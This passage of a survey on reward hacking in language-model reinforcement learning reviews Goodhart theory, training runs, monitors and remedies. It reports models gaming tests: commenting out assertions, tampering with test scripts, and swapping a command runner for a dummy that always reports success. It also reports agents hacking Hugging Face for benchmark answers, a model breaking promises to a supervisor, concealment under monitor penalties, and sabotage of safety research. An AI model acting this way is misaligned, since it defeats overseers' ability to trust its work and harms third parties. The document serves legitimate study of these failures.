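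In causal Goodhart, acting on the proxy breaks its connection with the goal. For example, informative answers tend to be long, but selecting for length does not make answers more informative. On Gao and colleagues' curves, causal Goodhart would look much like regressional Goodhart.

The adversarial form of Goodhart's law requires an agent whose goals differ from those of whoever set the measure. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak for this and warned that their curves may not hold for stronger ones. The patch in which o4-mini commented out the assertion need not be called adversarial. It is an extremal case whatever the model's motives, because it was a very different sort of program from those that developers use to check their tests.

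### Errors with heavy tails

The variance formula depends on the noise being normally distributed. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied heavy-tailed errors, whose probability falls more slowly than any exponential as the errors get larger.

Suppose the chance that the proxy score's error exceeds t is 1/t³. A policy could raise that chance to 1/t, which adds more than 1 to its average proxy score. With t = 1,000, this changes one output in a thousand, and the KL divergence from the original policy is only about 0.013 nats. If the errors were normal with standard deviation 1, raising the average error by 1 would require at least 0.5 nats. Heavy tails let a policy reach any proxy score with almost no KL divergence while being no more useful than the original policy, so a KL penalty cannot rule such policies out. The proof shows that these policies exist but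 doesn't show that training would find them.

Selecting for ever higher proxy scores eventually brings average usefulness back to where it started if the errors in the score are independent of usefulness and have a sufficiently heavier tail, because nearly all of the top scores then come from large errors. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) reports that proxy scores and usefulness even become negatively correlated among the very top scores when the errors follow a power law with a heavier tail than that of usefulness.

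Kwa and colleagues proved, however, that if errors are light-tailed and independent of usefulness, usefulness grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens, provided that it has no upper bound. They also sampled scores from two open reward models and found them consistent with light tails. When they searched directly for strings of text with extreme scores, the best one was so improbable that using it 1 per cent of the time would require a KL divergence of 13 nats and raise the average score by less than 0.03.

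Kwa and colleagues suspect that Gao and colleagues saw a decline because the errors were not independent of quality, so outputs with inflated scores also tended to be bad ones. Even errors that average zero at every level of quality can limit how much quality improves. Suppose a proxy is exact except for outputs within one standard deviation of average quality, where it adds a normally distributed error with twice the standard deviation of quality. The highest scores then go almost entirely to outputs in that range. However high the proxy rises, the selected outputs end up no more than one standard deviation better than average.

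### Which proxies can turn against the aim

Skalse and colleagues asked whether a proxy could be safe whatever path the optimisation takes. Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, with each clean room worth 1 to the robot's owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning both other rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, as long as the robot's only choice for each room is whether to clean it.

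The proxy is no longer safe once the robot can act at random. Suppose the robot cleans both the bedroom and the kitchen nine times out of ten and otherwise does nothing. On average, this policy earns a proxy score of 0.9 and is worth 1.8 to the owner. Always cleaning only the attic is worth just 1 to the owner, but it scores higher on the proxy, also at 1.

Skalse and colleagues proved that a useful unhackable proxy exists for any finite set of policies in which at least two behave differently. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a small gap in the proof by excluding sets in which all the policies' patterns of behaviour lie on a single line. The guarantee is little help for language models because training can adjust their probabilities continuously, so the set of possible policies is not finite. Considering only policies that score close to the maximum does not help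 either, because that set still contains a continuous range.

These theorems apply to finite environments, and any reversal in ranking counts, however small or unlikely to arise in training. Laidlaw and colleagues define hacking more narrowly, and *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates their definition. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under a reference policy, and it is hackable only if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy. A true-reward curve that falls from its peak but stays above its starting value shows overoptimisation but does not meet this definition.

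*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains geometrically how a decline happens. It represents each policy by how often the policy takes each action in each state. The possible policies then form a solid with flat faces, and any reward is a direction in that space.

In a simplified version, an agent divides its time between real repairs, r, and cosmetic changes that raise the score, c, with r + c at most 1. The proxy score is r + 2c, and the intended aim is measured by r + 0.2c. If the agent starts idle and follows the steepest increase in the proxy, it adds two units of cosmetic work for each unit of repair, and the aim rises as well. The agent runs out of time at r = 1/3 and c = 2/3, where the aim is 0.47. After that, it can raise the proxy only by replacing repairs with cosmetic changes, which lowers the aim to 0.2 once no repairs are left.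 The proxy's weights are the same throughout, but the aim rises at first because the agent still has time to do more of both.

If the angle between the two reward directions is less than 90 degrees, the first stretch of optimisation always improves performance on the intended aim. Each later boundary changes the direction of optimisation, and performance on the aim may then start to fall. In Karwowski and colleagues' experiments, which used small simulated environments with random rewards, it fell after an initial rise in 19.3 per cent of cases. That figure depends on how they sampled the rewards, so it is not an estimate for language models, but it shows that a decline is far from inevitable.

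The geometry also gives a stopping rule. Training should stop once the proxy gained per unit of movement drops below sin θ times its steepest possible rate, where θ is the largest angle the developer thinks possible between proxy and aim. In the repair example, the true angle is about 52 degrees, which gives a threshold of 1.77. The rate drops from 2.24 to 0.71 when time runs out, so the rule stops the agent exactly when the intended aim peaks. A developer who wrongly believed the angle was at most 10 degrees would use a threshold of 0.39 and keep training as the intended aim declined.

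With a correct bound, the rule prevented every decline in the experiments. But it is conservative, and on average it lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward, depending on the environment. It also requires an estimate of how often the policy takes each action in each state, which takes a lot of computation in large environments.

### How much pressure the data can support

None of this settles how much further developers can push if they collect more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived a limit from a deliberately simple model. Each possible response has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A prompt makes a random share p of the responses relevant. The developers have M comparisons between pairs of responses and may move the policy by at most K nats. The average gain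 over the starting policy is then at most

σ√(2 · min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

The limit has two parts. First, moving a policy by K nats can raise the average of a normally distributed quantity by at most σ√(2K). Second, M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The data contain no information about the others, so a policy can do no better than pick the best known one, and the largest of N normal values is on average at most σ√(2 ln N) above the mean.

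If p is 0.01 and M is 300,000 comparisons, the data support a divergence of about 8.7 nats and a gain of at most 4.17σ. Doubling the number of comparisons adds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, and raises the maximum gain by 4 per cent, to 4.33σ. For best-of-n sampling, this doubles the n that the data support, from about 16,000 to 33,000 samples, but doubling n adds very little at that level. Doubling the maximum gain would take about 65 quadrillion comparisons.

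Aouad and colleagues tested the effect of data with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons (M) and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 samples. For the smallest proxy, the predicted growth with the square root of ln M explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in this peak score, compared with 99.0 per cent for a plain logarithm and 57 per cent for linear growth. The results clearly show strongly diminishing returns to data, but they distinguish between the two logarithmic forms only for the larger proxies. The pattern seems to hold even when at least one of the assumptions fails, since the actual gold scores were not normally distributed.

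The formula limits the gain but does not predict a decline, and the proxy in Aouad and colleagues' proof cannot cause one. This proxy scores each response by its expected true reward given the comparisons, so a policy's average proxy score equals its average true reward. Optimising harder against it eventually stops helping but never hurts on average. *Embedded Agency* likewise calls regressional Goodhart the easiest kind to beat, because a Bayesian estimate already discounts the noise. But computing such an estimate requires correct assumptions about how rewards vary, and developers of real reward models do not have them.

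Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, used a similar set-up to reach a much darker conclusion. Their agent knows its environment perfectly and maximises a proxy that rewards outcomes. They call the result catastrophic if it falls below a threshold no higher than what an agent with no knowledge at all would achieve. To avoid this, the proxy must contain at least

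(1/α) · KL(v‖w)

bits of information about the true reward. Here α is the chance that even the most attainable outcome is within reach, v is the safety threshold, and w is roughly the value of pursuing an arbitrary objective. The KL divergence is between two coin flips with probabilities v and w.

This number depends heavily on the inputs. With v = 0.5, w = 0.01 and α at one in a million, it is 2.3 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes, which is no obstacle. Marklund and colleagues instead suppose that specifying a single outcome may take terabytes, and that a safe proxy must cover millions or billions of outcomes. Their theorem also assumes that the value of each outcome is independent of the others. They extend it to groups of outcomes with identical values, but the groups remain independent. Human preferences are surely more regular than that, so the theorem gives little reason to think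 that real reward models need anything like this much information.

They also proved a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Under a mild condition, however few bits the designer can convey, some proxy optimised with a limited amount of pressure does better than no knowledge at all. The theorem does not specify that amount.

### Graders that only pass or fail

Gao's curves come from learned reward models, which give nearly every output a different score. Unit tests give many outputs the same score, so the best-of-n formula overstates how far selection moves the policy. If a share q of outputs passes, selection can move the policy by at most ln(1/q) nats. On the easy bug from earlier, where 51 per cent of rollouts pass, the limit is 0.67 nats, even at n = 60,000.

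The shape of the curve changes too. If the tests accept every correct fix, and a random choice breaks ties, the chance of ending up with a correct fix is

(h/q) · (1 − (1 − q)ⁿ)

where h is the share of rollouts that are correct. This never falls as n grows. On the easy bug it rises from 50 to 98 per cent, and on the bug that the agent cannot fix it stays at zero. Best-of-n can lower the rate of correct fixes only if the tests reject some of them.

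Reinforcement learning lacks this protection. In the simulations by Moya, Thornley and Lin, correctness could rise and then fall even under a pass-or-fail grader.

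## What do long reinforcement-learning runs show?

Several teams have published training runs long enough to show exploits spreading. In most of these runs, gaming became more common as training went on, and in some the agent did less honest work while its score stayed high. But much of this evidence depends on monitors and graders that make mistakes, and in one study a better grader kept the share of wrongly credited gains steady throughout training.

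### A high pass rate with fewer honest fixes

The clearest case is in *The Verification Horizon*, for which the Qwen Team trained Qwen-Turbo to fix bugs, with test results as the reward. The team had already closed the leaks it knew about by deleting later versions of the software from each project's history and cutting off the network for tasks that didn't need it.

An automated review then searched the model's rollouts for seven kinds of suspicious behaviour. Five were associated with a lower pass rate. For example, the agent passed 41 per cent of the time when it tampered with the scripts that run the tests, compared with 60 per cent for all attempts. The other two were associated with a higher pass rate, 62 per cent when the agent looked up a fix elsewhere and 72 per cent when it retrieved a finished solution. Only 4 per cent of attempts involved retrieving a solution, but behaviour that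 passes more often becomes more common with training. These are only correlations, though. An agent might tamper with the scripts mainly when the bug is hard, which would lower the pass rate for those attempts whatever effect the tampering had.

The Qwen Team next compared training with and without a monitor, a program that searches the agent's commands, edits and network use for known shortcuts. They call a test pass *clean* if the attempt didn't trigger the monitor. In the run without penalties for shortcuts, the test pass rate could stay high while the clean-pass rate fell sharply late in training.

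The monitor didn't affect the reward in that run, so penalties can't have caused the fall. Shortcuts were replacing ordinary fixes, but the model may still have been able to fix the bugs itself, since a copied fix earns as much reward from the tests as an original one. Beigi and colleagues' coding model, described earlier, largely stopped hacking within 80 steps of being switched to complete tests.

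### How much did the monitor help?

In the other run, the Qwen Team lowered the reward whenever the monitor found a shortcut, and kept updating the monitor. After each stretch of training, a reviewing agent read a sample of recent rollouts, favouring those that had passed the tests or triggered the monitor. Recurring shortcuts went onto the list of patterns for the next stretch. Averaged over three benchmarks of real software bugs, passes using shortcuts fell from 28.57 to 0.56 per cent of attempts, and clean passes rose from 40.22 to 60.53 per cent.

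The same monitor supplied the penalty and defined a clean pass, so training a model not to trigger it can raise the clean score even if the model fixes no more bugs than before. Two other figures therefore help: the ordinary pass rate, which is clean plus flagged passes, and the agent's success rate when it took no known shortcut, which is clean passes divided by all unflagged attempts. Each cell in the table gives the result without the monitor, then with it.

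| Benchmark | All passes | Clean passes | Unflagged attempts that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | 77.8% → 65.7% | 36.5% → 65.0% | 75% → 66% |
| SWE-Bench Multilingual | 74.5% → 67.2% | 50.7% → 66.3% | 74% → 67% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 54.0% → 50.4% | 33.4% → 50.3% | 48% → 50% |
| Average | 68.8% → 61.1% | 40.2% → 60.5% | 66% → 61% |

A developer who looked only at the ordinary pass rate would have preferred the unmonitored model on all three benchmarks. After monitored training, unflagged attempts succeeded slightly more often on SWE-Bench Pro but no more often on the other two benchmarks. The clean score rose because the share of unflagged attempts rose from 62 to 99 per cent.

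That comparison may understate the monitored model's performance. If the unmonitored model took shortcuts mainly on hard bugs, its unflagged attempts were mostly on easier ones, and the monitored model nearly matched their success rate on a harder mix. But the clean score understates the unmonitored model's ability, because it counts every flagged pass as a failure, even on bugs the model could have fixed without a shortcut. Depending on how many such bugs there were, its real success rate could be anywhere from 40 to 69 per cent, a range that includes the monitored model's 61 per cent.

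The monitor may also have missed shortcuts. The reviewing agent looked for new patterns in the rollouts of the model in training, so the list may lack exploits that only the unmonitored model developed. If so, the unmonitored model's true clean rate would be below 40 per cent.

The monitor clearly changed how the agent worked, but it is much less certain that it also improved the agent's programming ability. A better test of that would be to run both models offline on bugs whose fixes they could not look up.

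### New exploits after the known leaks had closed

A fixed list of known leaks can go out of date during a single training run. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes training an open coding model that uses 3 billion of its 80 billion parameters at a time. The team knew that agents could find the official fix in a project's version history, so they removed the stored links and labels that led to it. In later stages of reinforcement learning, the agent began trying to retrieve the history from the internet.

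The agent needed the network to install packages and read documentation, so the team could not disconnect it. Instead, they blocked any command that combined a link to the project with a network tool, and told the agent that the action was prohibited. After inspecting rollouts by hand, they concluded that the blocker had effectively eliminated reward hacking.

The Qwen Team attribute the new exploits to the model's growing capability. Longer attempts may also have contributed, since the average attempt in the run with the blocker grew from 50 to 130 turns, giving the agent more opportunities to try something unusual. An exploit that requires several correct steps in a row is also likely to be very rare at first, which would delay its spread.

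Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (Xiao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar rise when the team left a known leak open. They trained Qwen3-32B on packaged copies of software projects that still contained the later fixes, and the model's attempts to look at those fixes increased during training. They counted attempts by searching the rollouts for certain commands. Programmers also use some of these commands for ordinary work, and the count includes attempts that found nothing useful, so it is better evidence of a trend than of how often the model cheated. For MiMo-V2-Flash itself, the team used cleaned copies and repeatedly checked that the model did not exploit the leak.

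In July 2026, agents running on an internal OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to retrieve the answers to a cybersecurity benchmark. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) lists this among the incidents that unchecked reward hacking might explain.

### Rubrics and the model that marks them

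Tests don't work for open questions, such as a patient's question about a symptom. Instead, developers often use a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for a good answer. A language model marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on medical and science questions. They trained it once with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three frontier models marked the same answers against the same rubrics but did not influence training. Before training, the weak grader agreed with the panel on 83 per cent of medical criteria and 76 per cent of science criteria, while the strong grader agreed on 92 per cent of both.

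Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training grader had newly marked as met and calculated the share, by weight, that all three panel members rejected. Under the weak grader, this share rose from 39 to 65 per cent for medical questions and from 63 to 75 per cent for science. It also rose by about 25 percentage points in medical runs with 14- and 32-billion-parameter models. Under the strong grader, it stayed between 15 and 21 per cent for medicine and between 19 and 28 per cent for science, with no upward trend.

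These percentages describe new gains only, so they can rise without any increase in errors as genuine improvement runs out. For example, if each check finds 40 wrongly credited criteria while the number of correct new ones falls from 60 to 20, the wrong share rises from 40 to 67 per cent. A grader that judges the same criterion inconsistently can also credit it as "new" several times.

A separate benchmark gives better evidence that the answers got worse. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, the model trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 with a score of 0.293. By step 450 it had lost a quarter of its improvement, although nothing in the weak grader's scores indicated that training should stop. The model trained with the strong grader was still improving at its last checkpoint, where it scored 0.316.

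The kinds of grading error hardly changed during training. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria and found three types in roughly equal numbers: the grader accepted part of a requirement, treated something implied as if the answer had stated it, or accepted a related point instead of the required one. The weak grader made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but in almost the same proportions. The coding agents were different because their tools let them reach new sources of information, and new kinds of exploit appeared late in their training.

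A strong grader also did not make up for what the rubrics left out. In the medical run with the strong grader, the panel preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's on 86 per cent of prompts when it judged by the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78 per cent when it judged without the rubric. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

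The rubrics probably encouraged this. About 90 per cent of their weight went to content that an answer should include, and less than 9 per cent to checking facts or penalising unwanted content. A longer answer can include more of the required content without losing many points for errors or unwanted material. The researchers found only a correlation between these criteria and longer answers with more false claims. They also trained each main set-up only once, so the exact figures could change with another random seed.

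### Ten runs with the same recipe

Repeating a run shows how much its outcome depends on chance. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B ten times on short programming problems, changing only the random seed. The model saw one test for each problem, and the rest were hidden. It received a reward of 1 for passing the visible test, minus 0.003 for every 100 characters of code.

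After 120 steps, seven of the ten models passed the visible test on 90 to 100 per cent of the evaluation problems, but each passed the full set of tests on only 1 problem out of 60. Two others had collapsed and passed nothing. Jiang and colleagues label the last model "alive and honest" because its visible and full scores were close, but it passed the visible test on only five problems and the full set on none.

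The length penalty may have helped the exploit replace real solutions. A program that only satisfies the visible test can be shorter than a real solution and so receive slightly more reward, even on problems the model can solve. GRPO's normalisation can then give this tiny advantage as much weight as a large one.

The same team also trained Qwen3-8B with a prompt that explicitly allowed shortcuts. Without a penalty, 82 to 91 per cent of its passes came from cheating. These rates are a poor guide to ordinary use, because the untrained model took shortcuts in only 0.9 per cent of 4,000 attempts with a neutral prompt. But the setup lets researchers compare remedies on a model that reliably learns to cheat.

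### Do the results extend beyond coding?

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of open models from before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. They gave the models eight kinds of task, including customer service, recording sales and programming against a faulty test. In every pair, the trained model gamed its tasks more often, a relative increase of 32 to 170 per cent. Averaged across the pairs, the rate rose by 301 per cent on coding tasks and 43 per cent on the others.

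Coding may stand out because the models had trained on many coding problems, where they could have learned exploits or a general style of reasoning that makes exploits easier to notice. Some of the increase comes from greater ability, since the earlier models sometimes couldn't get far enough in a task to game it. The models in one pair also differed by another form of preference training.

The study has only two points for each pair, so it doesn't show whether gaming rose steadily, jumped late or peaked before the end. Its finding that a larger reasoning budget has a weakly positive effect doesn't fill this gap, because that budget is how much a finished model may think before it answers, not how much training it has had.

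In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on text versions of the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small grid puzzles. The models were trained on a visible reward, while a hidden reward also measured whether they behaved as the designers intended. During training, the visible reward rose reliably, but the hidden reward did not improve and sometimes fell, so the gap between them widened.

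In the coding runs, the models had to discover the exploit during training, but here they failed to discover the intended behaviour. They began with enough skill to find a strategy that earned reward, and they settled on it before trying the safer one. Larger models, prompts that encouraged exploration, more precise credit for individual steps and a bonus for varied behaviour all failed to solve the problem.

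The puzzles are a harsh test because the prompt explains neither the goal nor the safety rules. In one of them, a boat earns points for crossing arrow tiles as it circles a track. When Çağatan and Zhao told an untrained Qwen3 model to complete laps, its average hidden reward rose from −9 to 22. Some of the gap between visible and hidden reward therefore comes from confusion about an unstated task.

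An agent that moves in an odd loop isn't always gaming its reward. GPT-5-mini sometimes moved back and forth between two tiles, much like the boat in CoastRunners, which had found a better way to score by looping. But GPT-5-mini's average visible reward was 9, compared with 24 for a model that completed laps.

### Which remedies worked during training?

Closing leaks has some effect. After the hardening described in *The Verification Horizon*, mining the project's history and tampering with tests were no longer associated with a higher pass rate. But developers can only close leaks they know about. The Qwen Team had judged hacking effectively eliminated in Qwen3-Coder-Next, but later wrote in *The Verification Horizon* that hardening the environment was insufficient on its own, since a better agent may find shortcuts nobody expected.

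Filtering is meant to remove faulty tasks, such as those with bug reports too vague to act on or tests that check for things the report never mentions. If an honest solution can't pass, a model can earn reward only through luck or an exploit. The Qwen Team built a judging agent that explores each task and decides whether its instructions are clear and match the tests. Tasks that a model never solved were much more likely to be faulty than tasks it usually solved.

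Training on the filtered tasks raised pass rates on two benchmarks and left a third about the same, but pass rates don't show whether filtering reduced gaming. Results from Jiang and colleagues hint that filtering alone may not be enough. Their unpenalised model cheated in 85 per cent of its passes after training on problems with correct visible tests, and in 82 per cent when they added problems whose visible tests were wrong. However, the prompt already allowed shortcuts, so faulty tests had little room to increase cheating.

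Including easier problems in training can also help. Wong and colleagues found that this reduced reward hacking, with or without a monitor, presumably because honest attempts then earned more of the reward. In simulations, Deng and colleagues found that putting easy problems first made exploits take over sooner than many other orders did. The two results are compatible if the benefit comes from having easy problems throughout training, so that honest work still earns rewards when the hard problems arrive.

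Penalties deter cheating only if they are large enough. Jiang and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the reward for passing. The penalty was a weight multiplied by a score between 0 and 1 from a monitor that read the model's internal activity as it wrote code. With a weight of 0.5, a cheating pass still earned about 0.56, while a failed attempt earned slightly less than zero. Cheating therefore remained the best option on any problem the model could not solve, and it accounted for 81 per cent of passes over the first 120 steps. In the runs that continued, that share reached 95 per cent between steps 140 and 240.

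With a penalty weight of 1, cheating made up 30 per cent of passes over the first 120 steps, but none between steps 260 and 360. Weights of 2 and 10 reduced it to between 1 and 5 per cent within 120 steps. Real work also improved. The share of attempts that passed honestly and also passed hidden tests, which played no part in the reward, rose from 3–6 per cent without a penalty to 16–19 per cent with a weight of 2 or 10. The Qwen Team's clean score lacks this kind of independent check.

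A penalty can also be too strong. Jiang and colleagues tried another monitor, which read the model's internal activity when the model was asked whether it had answered truthfully. Between steps 61 and 120, it gave honest passing code an average score of about 0.2, which a weight of 10 turned into a penalty of about 2, twice the reward for passing. Over ten runs, honest passes fell from 18 per cent of attempts at step 120 to 7 per cent at step 240 and 2 per cent at step 360. By then, 90 per cent of submissions were empty. Cheating stayed close to zero throughout, so anyone tracking only cheating would have thought the penalty a complete success. The team later refitted the monitor on more complete labels, and honest passes held up much better.

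Penalising what a monitor sees can also teach a model to conceal the behaviour rather than give it up.

Another option is to improve the grader. For web pages, the Qwen Team first used a judge that examined code and screenshots, and the model learned to write longer and longer code to get higher scores. They then built a judge that clicks buttons and fills in forms in a browser and scores what happens. Training with this judge raised test scores and kept code length stable. For everyday programming, they trained directly on engineers' replies to the agent, because they expected a stronger agent to exploit any fixed model of those replies. This raised the score on one private benchmark by 13.3 points, though that doesn't show that the method resists gaming.

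Developers can also stop training before the damage is done. Mahmoud and colleagues had the model answer with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less probable those answers became when they removed the rubric. The difference shrinks as the model learns to follow the rubric unprompted. In all four main runs, it was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked, so developers could use it to decide when to stop without an outside grader. But it measures how well the model has absorbed the rubric, so they cannot use it to detect a rubric that rewards the wrong things.

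The Qwen Team conclude that no fixed reward function can stay effective as a model becomes more capable. The coding runs fit this conclusion, because new shortcuts kept appearing. The rubric runs support only part of it. The strong grader stayed the same throughout training, and the share of gains it wrongly credited did not rise. The fixed rubric was the weaker part, since the model's answers became less accurate and less relevant even though the grader mostly applied the rubric correctly.

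## Does longer training change what the agent is trying to do?

An agent that games its tests may have learned a few exploits, or it may have learned to work out what its grader rewards and do that. An exploit stops working once developers fix the flaw it relies on, but an agent that works out what is rewarded can adapt when the grader changes. The most direct evidence that training can produce the second kind of agent comes from OpenAI's o3. During one stage of training, its behaviour depended increasingly on what it believed the grader would reward.

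### Three agents with the same score

Suppose three coding agents receive the same bug report. The first has learned to comment out failing assertions. The second looks for clues about how the grader will mark its patch and does whatever should score best. The third tries to give the developers working software. If the bug involves no assertion and the tests are thorough, all three submit an honest fix and earn a reward of 1. Training then reinforces the reasoning that led each agent to the fix.

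The agents' behaviour differs once the grader rewards something the developers don't want. If the grader starts to reward short code while the developers want readable code, the agent that tries to score well shortens its code and the one that tries to do what the developers want keeps it readable. The agent with the assertion trick keeps using it.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, defines *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. The agent that circled for points in CoastRunners was not reward-seeking in this sense, because it had no notion of a grader. A model can be much more reward-seeking on coding tasks than in conversation. The definition applies whether the model seeks the grader's approval for its own sake or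 as a means to something else, such as avoiding retraining.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Asking a model whom it serves doesn't help much, since a reward-seeker would give the answer it expects to score well. Højmark and colleagues reproduce a transcript in which a model decides to side with users because it expects graders to reward that. They therefore change the model's beliefs about the grader and measure how its behaviour changes.

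The researchers start with a choice that has no right answer, such as whether to build a Python list with a loop or a one-line "comprehension". A language model writes about 4,600 documents, including memos, articles and forum posts, set in a world where OpenAI's grader rewards comprehensions, and about 4,600 more in which users prefer loops. The researchers train one copy of the model under study on both sets, and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. Both copies then write code for the same tasks, using prompts that mention neither preference.

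Let R₁ be the share of programs with comprehensions from the copy that believes the grader wants them, and R₂ the share from the copy that believes users want them. The measure is the difference in log-odds:

gap = ln(R₁/(1 − R₁)) − ln(R₂/(1 − R₂))

The gap is positive when the grader's preferences influence the model more than the users' do, and zero when both influence it equally.

The documents have to set two authorities against each other because models infer one authority's preferences from the other's. In an early experiment, the team took a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership and taught it that EU law favoured comprehensions. The model concluded that the leadership must support EU law, so it wrote comprehensions. A model that serves users could likewise guess that users want whatever the grader rewards. The documents also never show an AI model complying with anyone's preference,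 so the copies have no such behaviour to imitate.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right authority for all three. On three other sets of tasks, it scored the user-pleasing version as slightly favouring the grader. It scored the original model as favouring the grader more, so it still detected the direction of the change. The method therefore seems more reliable for comparing versions of a model than for establishing whom a single version is trying to please.

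### What changed during the o3 run

The team applied the method to four checkpoints from o3's reinforcement learning, taken while training aimed only at capability and before any safety training. They made 36 fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint, covering three choices of coding style and every pairing of four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law.

The gap in the grader's favour, averaged over 14 kinds of coding task, grew between the earliest and latest checkpoints, whichever of the three other authorities the grader was paired with. The estimated probability of an increase was 1.000 for each pairing. The pairings without the grader serve as controls, since a general change in how the model responds to such documents would probably affect them too. Their gaps changed comparatively little, although the gap between users and EU law probably rose slightly (probability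 0.98).

The trend was much weaker on some tasks. On a set of ordinary programming exercises, the probability that the grader had gained influence over the agent was only 0.60 to 0.81, depending on which authority opposed it. On coding tasks that included an ethical dilemma, the grader probably lost influence relative to users.

Coding style is harmless, so the team also tested honesty. To get the access it needs for this task, the agent must promise a supervisor never to use a certain editing tool, but it can't finish without using that tool. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and a leadership that demands honesty. The other set swapped these preferences. The table shows how often the agent broke its promise.

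| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint was already breaking promises at close to the 87 per cent rate before it read the documents, so they didn't teach it to do so. It became honest when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, even though those documents also described a leadership that wanted the task finished. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate of broken promises well below its starting level, perhaps because they made honesty more prominent in general. A second test, on falsifying regulatory reports, also produced a small gap at the early checkpoint and a large one at the late checkpoint.

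Better recall of the documents could explain part of the change. On ten of the coding tasks, the late checkpoint mentioned their contents in about 11 per cent of its longest chains of reasoning, compared with 1 per cent for the early one. Højmark and colleagues repeated the analysis on only the rollouts that recalled the preferences correctly, and the gap still grew. But on each of those ten tasks, at most 1.1 per cent of the early checkpoint's rollouts passed this filter, so the check is weak. The models had also read equal amounts about each authority but recalled almost only the grader's preferences while they worked, so thinking of the grader unprompted may be part of reward-seeking.

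In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), a post on OpenAI's alignment research blog, Schoen and Nitishinskaya examined the same stretch of training and found that the model reasoned more and more about how its tasks were scored or monitored, even on tasks where its reasoning did not get longer. The observed rate of successful reward hacking in the training environments stayed very low, so anyone tracking only exploits would have seen little change.

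All of this comes from a single run, but there is some sign of the same trend elsewhere. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's findings that unspoken reasoning about graders also grew during the training of Claude Fable 5, and that suppressing the model's internal representation of the grader lowered its training reward.

### A set of exploits or a general tendency?

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained versions of two open models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, on coding tasks until they passed by editing the test files. Højmark and colleagues compared these versions with the originals. On short Python tasks, the average shift towards the grader's preference for comprehensions or loops rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned the exploits the models had learned, so the team infer that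 the models had acquired a broad tendency to satisfy graders.

*Reward hacking without egregious misalignment* (Yudelson and Ivanov, 2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion after training the same two base models on a varied set of hackable coding environments. The models learned many exploits, and gpt-oss-120b replaced the program that ran its commands with a dummy that always reported success. The models also hacked more often in some environments they had never seen, but in others they tried one idea and gave up. In a maze task, the model rarely looked for the file that contained the reward function, though it found and gamed the file when it did look. Yudelson and Ivanov infer that the models had learned a set of exploits and a slight preference for using them.

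The two findings may be compatible. The documents in the belief experiment gave the model the grader's preference, so it only had to act on it. In the maze, the model had to find out what the grader rewarded. Training to hack may have made these models more likely to follow a grader's preferences when they already know them, without making them persistent in finding out what a new grader rewards.

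### When hacking spreads to other misbehaviour

Learning to hack can also change behaviour unrelated to the tests. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic introduced a model to several exploits through prompts or synthetic documents, then trained it on coding environments from Anthropic's production training. According to Rogero, learning to hack drastically increased deception, interference with monitors and sabotage of safety research. Researchers call this spread from narrow training to broad misbehaviour *emergent misalignment*.

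According to *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), the wider misbehaviour in the experiment appeared after the model had discovered the exploits. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) traced the timing in a replication that used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and coding problems with deliberately wrong tests. Misalignment rose alongside hacking, but did not rise in runs where the model never learned to hack. An evaluation run before the hacking began would have missed both the hacking and the misalignment.

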